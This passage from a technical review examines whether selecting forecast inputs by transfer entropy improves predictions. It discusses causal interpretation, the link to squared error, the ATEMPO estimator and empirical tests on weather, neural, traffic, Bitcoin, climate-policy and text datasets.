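| | 3 | 0.27 | 0.47 (2) | 0.48 (3) |
| Vegetation, 15 candidates | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (3) |
| | 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 (2) | 0.47 (3) |
| | 3 | 0.27 | 0.47 (1) | 0.48 (2) |
| Benchmark, third variable | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 (2) | 0.09 (2) |
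| | 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 (1) | 0.13 (2) |
| | 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 (1) | 0.13 (3) |

TEFS kept most of the predictive value with fewer series, but it never beat the best rival here. The comparison favours the rivals, because their result is the best of four versions, chosen by score on the test data. The method without Y's past did worse, with an R² of about 0.35 for vegetation with five candidates. Its regression also left out Y's past, though, so the choice of series doesn't explain the whole gap.

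### Newer methods

Recent studies don't all use conditional transfer entropy. Andrews and colleagues still rank candidates by pairwise transfer entropy in ATEMPO, which requires only one fit per candidate but can't detect redundancy between candidates.

*Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) predicts a quality measure in a distillation column from seven process variables at lags of up to 100 steps. Its method selects inputs by cross mapping, which checks how well the history of one series can reconstruct another. Selection by transfer entropy, included for comparison, kept 57 consecutive lags of one variable. Neighbouring lags of a slow industrial process are probably largely redundant, so a later step would need to remove some of them. The paper reports better and more stable predictions with its own method, and finds that the number of inputs alone doesn't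 determine performance.

### Is a selected series a cause?

Bonetti and colleagues call the selected series causal, but that claim requires stronger assumptions than forecasting does. One is that the data include every common driver. In the common-driver example, conditional transfer entropy can remove D's effect only if D is in the data. If D is missing, X passes every test, no matter how long the series are.

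James and colleagues object to the causal reading even when there are no hidden variables. In one example, X is a series of fair coin tosses and Yₜ₊₁ is 1 exactly when Xₜ and Yₜ differ. T(X→Y) is one bit, which suggests that one bit flows from X to Y at each step. But X's past alone gives no information about Yₜ₊₁, and we could equally condition on X first and credit the whole bit to Y's past. Because the information comes from both together, James and colleagues argue that transfer entropy overstates the flow from X. In the example with two coins, pairwise transfer entropy is zero and understates the coins' influence.

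They conclude that networks of pairwise arrows can misrepresent a system, because an arrow between two series cannot show a dependence that exists only among three. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, which is how a forecaster uses it. In their example, a forecaster who already has Y's past gains one full bit from X, whichever series that information is attributed to.

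A causal effect is a change in Y that results from setting X to a different value. Ay and Polani, in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a measure based on such interventions. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, write it out. In the notation used here, it is

Σ p(s) p(x|ŝ) p(y|x̂,ŝ) log [p(y|x̂,ŝ) / Σ p(x′|ŝ) p(y|x̂′,ŝ)]

A hat marks a value that someone sets instead of observing, and S contains the other direct causes of Y. The ratio compares Y's distribution after setting X to x with the average of such distributions over the values X would normally take. In the common-driver example, setting X does not change Y, so the measure is zero even though the transfer entropy is 0.144 nats.

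Transfer entropy can also be zero when the causal effect is as large as possible. In the earlier binary chain, X and Y each copy the other's last value with some probability and otherwise toss a coin. Suppose the copying probability is the same in both directions:

| Copying probability | T(X→Y), nats | Effect of setting X, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.131 |
| 0.8 | 0.146 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.495 |
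| 1 | 0 | 0.693 |

When copying is certain, Y's value from two steps earlier determines its next value, so a forecaster doesn't need X, even though changing X would still change Y. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) also finds that transfer entropy disappears in a similar pair of chains.

Lizier and Prokopenko compare the two measures in a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states. After conditioning on 16 past states of the receiving cell, the transfer entropy from one neighbour was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after also conditioning on the other neighbour. The interventional measure was 0.523 bits. Much of the pattern repeats, so a cell's own past predicts it well even though its neighbours still cause its changes.

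With only one past state, the conditional transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bits, almost equal to the causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore suggest using it to approximate the causal effect when intervention is impossible, provided that the history includes only the past states that directly affect the next one and that the analyst conditions on the right other causes. Forecasters instead need a history long enough to include everything useful in Y's past, so a single estimate may not suit both forecasting and approximating the causal effect.

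*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) sets out conditions that a measure of causal strength should meet, and shows that transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's interventional measure both fail some of them in systems of three variables or fewer.

### When a forecaster needs causes

In ordinary forecasting, an input only has to improve the forecast, so a forecaster can keep one that isn't a cause, such as Albany's temperature for forecasting Boston's. This reasoning fails if the link between the input and the real driver breaks after the forecaster has fitted the model. In the common-driver example with D unobserved, the best forecast of Yₜ₊₁ is 0.5Xₜ, which has a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 without X. If a new policy then sets X independently of D but leaves X's variance unchanged, the old forecast's error rises to 2.5, which is worse than not using X. Raising X by one unit would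 also leave Y unchanged, although the forecast would rise by half a unit. If the model had used D instead, its error would have stayed at 1.

Transfer entropy cannot predict such a break, because it describes only the period the data cover. Andrews and colleagues make this point about their own method. Causal selection may help. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) reports that selecting predictors with PCMCI improved forecasts of household electricity demand and made them more robust to changes in the data. That is one case study, and PCMCI's results also depend on which drivers were recorded. Even direct causes can become unreliable predictors, because a change of regime can alter the strength of their effect.

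A change of regime can also make a discarded series important. Lizier and Prokopenko mention a short circuit that starts a fire only under certain conditions. If the record never contains those conditions without another source of fire, the link can't be detected with transfer entropy. The same problem arises when a cause hardly varies. Suppose Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Xₜ + ε, where ε has variance 1 and X has a variance of only 0.04 in the training period, like an interest rate that stays almost fixed for years. The transfer entropy is 0.005 nats, so a selection rule could easily drop X. If X's variance later rises to 4, the model without X has a mean squared error of 2, twice the error with X. When theory identifies such a cause, the forecaster has good reason to keep it despite its low transfer entropy.

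## Whether selection by transfer entropy improves forecasts

The methods in the last two sections choose series by transfer entropy, but forecasters judge the choice by forecast errors on new data. In theory, transfer entropy is related exactly to forecast error for Gaussian series but only loosely for others, so whether selecting by it improves forecasts is largely an empirical question.

### From transfer entropy to squared error

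For jointly Gaussian series, adding X as a predictor multiplies the lowest achievable mean squared error by e^(−2T), where T is the transfer entropy from X to the response in nats. A transfer entropy of 0.05 nats therefore corresponds to a 9.5% reduction in that error.

| T(X→Y), nats | Cut in mean squared error | Cut in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
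| 0.10 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 39.3% | 22.1% |
| 0.50 | 63.2% | 39.3% |

For other distributions, transfer entropy gives only a limit. A Gaussian variable has the highest entropy of all variables with the same variance. It follows that any forecast of Yₜ₊₁ from inputs W has

mean squared error ≥ e^(2H(Yₜ₊₁|W)) / (2πe)

The right-hand side is known as the entropy power. Adding X to the inputs multiplies it by e^(−2T), so a high transfer entropy reduces the lower bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. In the earlier example of a coin that affects only the spread of Y, the transfer entropy from the coin to Y is 0.216 nats, which reduces the bound from 0.721 to 0.468. The Gaussian formula would give a 35% reduction in error, but the lowest achievable error is 0.833 with or without the coin.

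The formula can also underestimate the improvement. In the example where Y depends on X², using X cuts the error by a third. By the formula, that reduction would require a transfer entropy of 0.203 nats, but the actual transfer entropy is lower.

The bound by Bonetti and colleagues limits how much error a forecaster adds by dropping a series with low transfer entropy. For squared error, transfer entropy is therefore a safer guide to which series to drop than to which to include.

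For a linear model, Geweke's F measures the improvement in forecasts more directly than T does. Adding X as a predictor reduces the model's squared error by a fraction 1 − e^(−F), whatever the distribution of the data. If the link is nonlinear, T may be much higher than F/2, but the excess doesn't improve the linear model's forecasts.

These gains assume that the forecaster knows the coefficients. Estimating p coefficients from n observations multiplies the expected squared error of a linear forecast by about 1 + p/n. If X brings q lags into the model, it pays for itself only if, roughly,

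T(X→Y) > q/(2n)

With 24 lags, a predictor with a transfer entropy of 0.05 nats improves forecasts only if the training record has more than about 250 observations. In general, the transfer entropy must exceed q/(2n), where q is the number of lags and n is the number of observations. The Gaussian estimate has an expected bias of the same size, so the raw estimate should exceed q/n. The Akaike criterion gives the same rule.

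A predictor can pass a significance test without improving forecasts. With 20 lags and 1,000 observations, a transfer entropy estimate of 0.018 nats is significant at the 5% level. Subtracting the bias of 0.010 nats leaves 0.008, which is too little to offset the forecast error added by estimating 20 coefficients.

### What a fair test needs

Selection is part of fitting the model, so it should use only the training period. Suppose a forecaster screens 100 useless series, with one lag each, on a record of 100 observations. The highest of the 100 transfer entropy estimates is typically about 0.036 nats, which would imply a 7% cut in squared error. The forecaster would discover the mistake only by testing on data that the screening had not used.

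If forecasts using the selected predictors beat forecasts from Y's own past alone, the predictors help, but transfer entropy may not have been a good way to choose them. To show that it was, a study must also compare these forecasts with ones that use all the candidates, an equal number of randomly chosen candidates, and candidates chosen by methods that need less computation. These methods include the linear Granger test and the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

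### How ATEMPO estimates every lag at once

The most extensive forecasting tests come from Andrews and colleagues, who used ATEMPO. Like other diffusion-based estimators, it compares a network's noise predictions with and without X's past. It covers every lag in one fit as follows:

1. For each training example, draw the history lengths k (for X) and l (for Y) at random, and hide all older values. A mask tells the network which values are hidden, so that it doesn't mistake them for zeros.
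2. Also give the network the example's position in the recording, so that the relation between X and Y can change over time.
3. After training, estimate the transfer entropy for each k and subtract the value for k − 1. The result is what lag k adds to the newer lags and Y's own past.

The subtraction in step 3 is prone to error because the errors of two separate estimates add up. TENDE needs a separate fit for each history length, and its errors at neighbouring lengths had a correlation of only 0.05. ATEMPO's estimates come from the same network, and their errors had a correlation of 0.72, so they largely cancelled. The standard deviation of a single lag's estimated contribution fell from 0.026 nats with TENDE to 0.008 nats with ATEMPO.

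### Weather forecasts

WEATHER-5K is a public benchmark of hourly temperature, dew point, wind direction, wind speed and pressure at 5,672 weather stations. By default, models use the latest 48 hours of all five variables (240 values) to forecast the next 168 hours. Andrews and colleagues also used 240 values but chose the 48 hours from the previous 336.

To choose the lags, they fitted ATEMPO to each of the 25 ordered pairs of variables, including each variable with itself, at 300 stations. They averaged the 25 lag profiles and kept the 48 highest-ranked lags for every variable and station. The selection used only the training years, 2014 to 2021, and the test year was 2023. Because all five variables stay in the model, the experiment tests the choice of lags, not the choice of series.

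Across all 5,672 stations, the selected lags cut the mean squared error of iTransformer, a neural forecasting model, by 7.25%. This result comes from one training run with each set of inputs and compares the selected lags only with the default. The tests on the 300 stations include more baselines. The table gives the error with the latest 48 hours as input and the percentage change from that error with other inputs. CCMI, an alternative estimator, trains a classifier to measure conditional mutual information.

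| Forecasting model | Error, latest 48 hours | 48 random hours | 48 hours by ATEMPO | 48 hours by CCMI | All 336 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.522 | −3.0% | −6.1% | −6.1% | −5.8% |
| DLinear | 0.551 | −8.5% | −10.2% | −10.8% | −12.5% |
| PatchTST | 0.548 | −8.7% | −11.0% | −11.3% | −9.5% |
| Pyraformer | 0.469 | +4.5% | +1.8% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.648 | −2.0% | −3.7% | −8.0% | −18.0% |

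Randomly chosen hours produce about half of the gain for iTransformer and most of it for DLinear and PatchTST. Much of the benefit therefore comes from looking back two weeks instead of two days, not from choosing the right hours.

Pyraformer did worse with selected hours than with the latest 48. Andrews and colleagues point out that it combines neighbouring input rows, which assumes they are consecutive hours. With its default input, Pyraformer had a lower error than any other model in the table with any inputs. An iTransformer user would therefore have reduced error more by switching to Pyraformer than by changing the lags.

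Chronos-2, a model pretrained on other time series and used here without further training, did far better with the full window than with only the selected hours. It requires evenly spaced inputs, so the researchers marked the unselected hours as missing.

CCMI matched ATEMPO's accuracy but needed 8,400 fits and 4.4 hours, compared with ATEMPO's 25 fits and 1.8 hours. Other transfer entropy estimators did worse. Lags chosen by MINE, a neural estimator, didn't improve iTransformer's forecasts. With DLinear, lags chosen by either MINE or a nearest-neighbour estimator did worse than hours chosen at random. But on synthetic data, MINE's estimates were the most accurate after ATEMPO's, with a mean error of 11.9%, compared with 24.0% for CCMI. Accurate estimates on simulated systems evidently don't guarantee a useful ranking of real lags.

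The random baseline in the table is a single draw of 48 hours. Ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients, took little enough computation for the researchers to run 20 draws. These had an average error of 0.481, with a standard deviation of 0.012, compared with 0.473 for ATEMPO's lags. A lucky random draw could easily have matched ATEMPO.

ATEMPO's advantage was larger with fewer inputs. With 24 lags, it cut the ridge error by 3.8%, compared with 0.9% for random lags. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the choice was limited to 67 candidate lags concentrated at recent hours. Random draws then did better than ATEMPO with 12 or 16 lags, and equally well with 24. This suggests much of ATEMPO's advantage came from including enough recent hours, which a simple rule could also do.

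Some of the selected lags look like errors. At least seven of the 48 fell in the oldest seven hours of the window, and removing that group raised the ridge error by only 0.09%. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the estimation error grows with k. The ranking measures information about the next hour, but the forecasts run up to a week ahead. The best lags may differ between these horizons. The weather tests include no Granger or lasso baseline.

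### Brain recordings

Andrews and colleagues also selected lags for three tasks using recordings from monkeys making reaching movements. One task forecasts finger velocity 200 milliseconds ahead, and the other two infer finger or hand velocity from brain activity. Each method chose five lags from the training data, and a ridge regression used them to make predictions. ATEMPO's lags explained 63.5% of the variance on average, compared with 61.0% for the best of eight other methods.

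Simple rules were hard to beat, however. Five evenly spaced lags, which require no estimation, averaged 62.9%. On inferring finger velocity, ATEMPO did worse than choosing the lags with the highest correlations when the budget was small:

| Extra lags | ATEMPO | Highest correlation | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.425 | 0.384 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.448 | 0.468 |

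The figures are R², the share of variance explained. Neighbouring values of brain activity contain much of the same information, and ATEMPO's subtraction assigns this shared information to the newest lag. ATEMPO therefore selected the most recent lags first, although an older lag was a better single addition to the model. Greedy forward selection is a better choice than ATEMPO for a forecaster who can include only a few lags.

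### Lags that change over time

In another test, the true lag from X to Y was 2 in the first half of each simulated recording and 5 in the second. Most methods that estimated one lag for the whole recording had about four times the squared error of a forecast that used the true lags. ATEMPO identified the correct lag in every window, and its error matched that of the forecast that used the true lags.

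Re-estimating the lag in each window also worked when the windows were long. With 1,000 observations per window, most of the transfer entropy estimators came within 10% of the ideal error. With 125 observations, the best of them had 1.83 times the ideal error, and the others at least 2.8 times.

The forecasts in this test were for new simulations in which the lag changed at the same point, so the change time that ATEMPO used still applied. A real forecaster has to predict beyond the end of the recording, where the next change is unknown.

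### Choosing series instead of lags

A separate test by Andrews and colleagues is closer to ordinary variable selection. For each of ten responses per dataset, they ranked the other series by pairwise transfer entropy, using 24 lags each of the candidate and the response. They fitted ATEMPO on training data only and chose the number of series using a validation part of the training period.

They compared this with four other selectors: ChronoEpilogi, the group lasso, ranking by correlation in the training data, and random subsets. ChronoEpilogi, published by Vareille and colleagues in 2024, looks for the smallest set of series that gives the best forecast. The group lasso keeps or drops all the lags of a series together. They then used ridge regression to forecast one step ahead. The table shows the average R² in the test period, with the number of series in brackets. It omits the correlation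 and random selectors.

| Dataset | Own past | ATEMPO | ChronoEpilogi | Group lasso | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.882 | 0.901 (30) | 0.899 (24) | 0.900 (36) | 0.824 (320) |
| Solar | 0.988 | 0.989 (13) | 0.990 (10) | 0.990 (10) | 0.988 (136) |
| PEMS-BAY (road traffic) | 0.927 | 0.925 (4) | 0.927 (5) | 0.927 (8) | −0.831 (324) |
| Traffic | 0.787 | 0.710 (13) | 0.842 (13) | 0.792 (38) | −1.048 (861) |

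Selection helped most clearly on the electricity data. Forecasts that used every series were worse than forecasts from the target's own past alone, because 320 series with 24 lags each require 7,680 coefficients. Adding the 30 series that ATEMPO selected cut the squared error of the own-past forecast by about 16%, which would correspond to a transfer entropy of 0.088 nats if the data were Gaussian. But the group lasso did just as well, so the gain came from selecting series and not specifically from using transfer entropy.

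On Solar and PEMS-BAY, other series explained almost nothing beyond the response's own past. The same was true of METR-LA, another road traffic dataset, where that past alone gave an R² of 0.884 and ATEMPO's selection gave 0.885.

On Traffic, ATEMPO's selection raised the squared error by 36% compared with forecasting each response from its own past, while ChronoEpilogi's lowered it by 26%. Andrews and colleagues attribute this to changes in variance. The series were scaled to a standard deviation of about 1 in training, but this rose to 1.2 or 1.3 in the second half of the test period, and some series changed much more. One series, whose standard deviation reached 3.2 times its training value, was among ATEMPO's top five for three of the ten responses. Four of ATEMPO's 50 top-five choices were series whose standard deviation had at least doubled, compared with one for ChronoEpilogi and none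 for the group lasso.

This explanation is plausible, because a coefficient fitted to a calm series can produce large errors when the series becomes volatile. A run without the unstable series would have tested it directly, but the paper reports none. The paper attributes the result to changing data and not to the quality of selection. For a forecaster the two are hard to separate, because ChronoEpilogi improved the forecast despite the same change.

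The test is also limited because its forecast model, ridge regression, is linear. The model could make little use of any nonlinear links that ATEMPO detected, and the group lasso was a better match for it.

### Net transfer as a graph

A forecaster can keep every series in the data and use transfer entropy to decide which ones a neural network should combine. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Transfer Entropy Graph*, using a graph neural network, which updates its description of each series using the series linked to it. They linked two series if the net transfer, T(X→Y) − T(Y→X), exceeded 0.005. For comparison, they ran the same network with every series linked to every other. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error from using the selected links instead of all links.

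| Data | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, 8 series | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Household energy, 26 series | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Nasdaq shares, 82 series | 3% | 13% | 5% |

The selected links improved forecasts in all nine cases. They were chosen using only the training and validation data. The 21% gain on exchange rates is partly due to a weak baseline, because the fully linked network did worse on them than an ordinary vector autoregression. The gain over the best competing method was about 5%.

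Duan and colleagues did not test random links or links based on correlation. Having fewer links might help regardless of which are kept, so the result doesn't show that transfer entropy chose the right ones. They also describe the links both as transfer entropy and as "neural Granger causality", which selects inputs with a penalised neural network, and don't make clear which method produced the results. Net transfer, like the directionality index used to sort cryptocurrencies into roles, misses a useful predictor if the transfer in the opposite direction is larger.

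### Bitcoin and US stocks

*What drives bitcoin?*, by García-Medina and Luu Duc Huynh, tests whether selected predictors help forecast if Bitcoin's price will rise or fall the next day. The 25 candidates include other cryptocurrencies, metals, stock indices, Google searches and the tone of prominent Twitter accounts. For each one, the study estimated transfer entropy with 1,000 combinations of settings and tested each estimate against 100 surrogates.

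This screen removed only the NASDAQ index and Tesla shares. It was lenient because a useless candidate had 1,000 chances to look significant. It also appears to have used all 1,470 days from January 2017 to January 2021, including the test period.

The study then trained five neural network designs with five sets of inputs. One set consisted of local transfer entropies, the daily log ratios whose average is the transfer entropy. The table shows results averaged over the five designs. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen rising day a higher chance of a rise than a randomly chosen falling day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

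| Inputs | AUC, validation | AUC, test | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's own past | 0.536 | 0.494 | 61.9% |
| All 25 candidates | 0.565 | 0.494 | 53.6% |
| 23 selected candidates | 0.564 | 0.503 | 54.8% |
| Local transfer entropies | 0.526 | 0.487 | 51.9% |
| Selected candidates and local transfer entropies | 0.553 | 0.496 | 54.7% |

In the validation period, the other series improved the forecasts, but selecting 23 of them was no better than using all 25. In the test period, none of the input sets had clear predictive power. With 107 test days, the AUC of a useless model has a standard error of about 0.06, far larger than any difference in the test column.

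The high test accuracy of the own-past models is misleading. Bitcoin rose on about 66% of the test days, and these models mostly predicted a rise. Predicting a rise every day would have been more accurate than any of the 25 combinations of design and inputs. The paper concludes that Bitcoin "seems to self-regulate" in volatile times and doesn't need additional drivers, but the AUC shows that Bitcoin's own past didn't improve the forecasts either.

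The study did not compare transfer entropy with Granger causality, lasso or random selection. As applied here, transfer entropy screened out almost no candidates, so the results give little evidence of how well it selects variables.

In 2020, Kim, Ku and colleagues forecast the direction of US stock prices with effective transfer entropy as an additional input. Their study tested whether the measure is itself a useful predictor, not whether it selects good predictors. According to *What drives bitcoin?*, their two accuracy measures barely exceeded 0.6, and it was unclear whether they had used a separate test set.

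### Climate policy uncertainty

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* forecasts a monthly index of how often US newspapers discuss uncertainty about climate policy. The study screened 137 economic and financial series as possible predictors, using four methods: transfer entropy, the linear Granger test, cross-correlation and wavelet coherence, which measures correlation at particular times and frequencies. It generally kept a series if at least two methods supported it, and it removed near-duplicates, leaving 60.

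This rule removes much of the reason for using transfer entropy. The other three methods mainly detect linear relations, so the rule would normally exclude a purely nonlinear link that only transfer entropy detects.

The study then fitted eight forecasting models using the 60 series, with and without Google search data. Its preferred model, a Bayesian structural time series model, was the most accurate for the main US index at 6, 12 and 24 months. At 24 months, with the Google data, its mean absolute error was 44.7, compared with 59.3 for the next best model. At 3 months, however, another model's error was about half that of the preferred model. Each horizon has only one test period, so the 3-month result is based on three observations.

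These results compare only forecasting models, since every model received the 60 screened series. The study includes no forecast from all 137 series, from the index's own past alone, or from the series chosen by the Granger test alone. The preferred model also selects variables itself, by giving most coefficients a high prior probability of being zero, and this could explain more of its success than the screening does. The study describes its forecasts as free of leakage from the test period but doesn't specify whether the screening used only training data.

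The paper does offer some evidence that extra inputs can make forecasts less accurate. Its deep learning models generally performed worse when the Google series were added. The paper attributes this to the models' lack of variable selection and to the short record, which has at most 432 months for training.

### Text as a predictor

Predictors can also be text. Andrews and Mengaldo (2026), in *When Does Text Inform?*, built a benchmark to test whether information measures can identify useful text before anyone trains a forecasting model. The response variable is a sine wave interrupted at random by flat stretches. Each time step has a correct description of what the wave will do next, an incorrect one, and an irrelevant one.

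A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 16. They then estimated the transfer entropy from the text to the series, which is the information the text gives about the next value when at most two past values of the wave are already known. They used six estimators and only the training period, which has 1,279 described time steps.

All six estimators gave the highest value to the correct text, which also produced the best forecasts. Incorrect text should come second, because 70% of it states the opposite of the truth and a model can learn to reverse it. The nearest-neighbour estimator gave incorrect and irrelevant text almost the same value. An estimator based on canonical correlations, which assumes Gaussian data, distinguished them. For a single response, this estimator equals half of Geweke's F, so a linear Granger measure would have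 ranked the three kinds of text correctly. On seven real datasets, where the text had a weaker effect, the estimators' performance differed more.

Andrews and colleagues tested ATEMPO on the same benchmark. They shifted the text by one to six steps, used ATEMPO to find the lag, and forecast the wave with ridge regression. In the table, "shuffled text" is the correct text in random order. The last three columns give the change in squared error from adding one lag of text to the wave's own past.

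| Text | Estimated transfer, nats | ATEMPO's lag | Lag 1 | Random lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.52 | −41.3% | −15.6% | −10.4% |
| Incorrect | 0.21 | −1.1% | −7.9% | −3.1% |
| Irrelevant | 0.14 | +2.4% | +0.7% | +1.3% |
| Shuffled | 0.15 | +1.2% | +1.5% | +1.2% |

The transfer entropy estimates appear to have used the whole series, including the forecast test period. This probably made little difference for the correct text, because the lag was fixed and its effect was strong.

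For the incorrect text, the lag ATEMPO chose gave a worse forecast than a random lag, although the estimated transfer entropy was higher than for the irrelevant text. For the irrelevant text, the estimate of 0.14 nats would imply a 24% cut in squared error under the Gaussian formula, but the forecast became slightly worse. The shuffled text shows why, since the estimate here is about 0.15 nats even when there is no transfer to detect.
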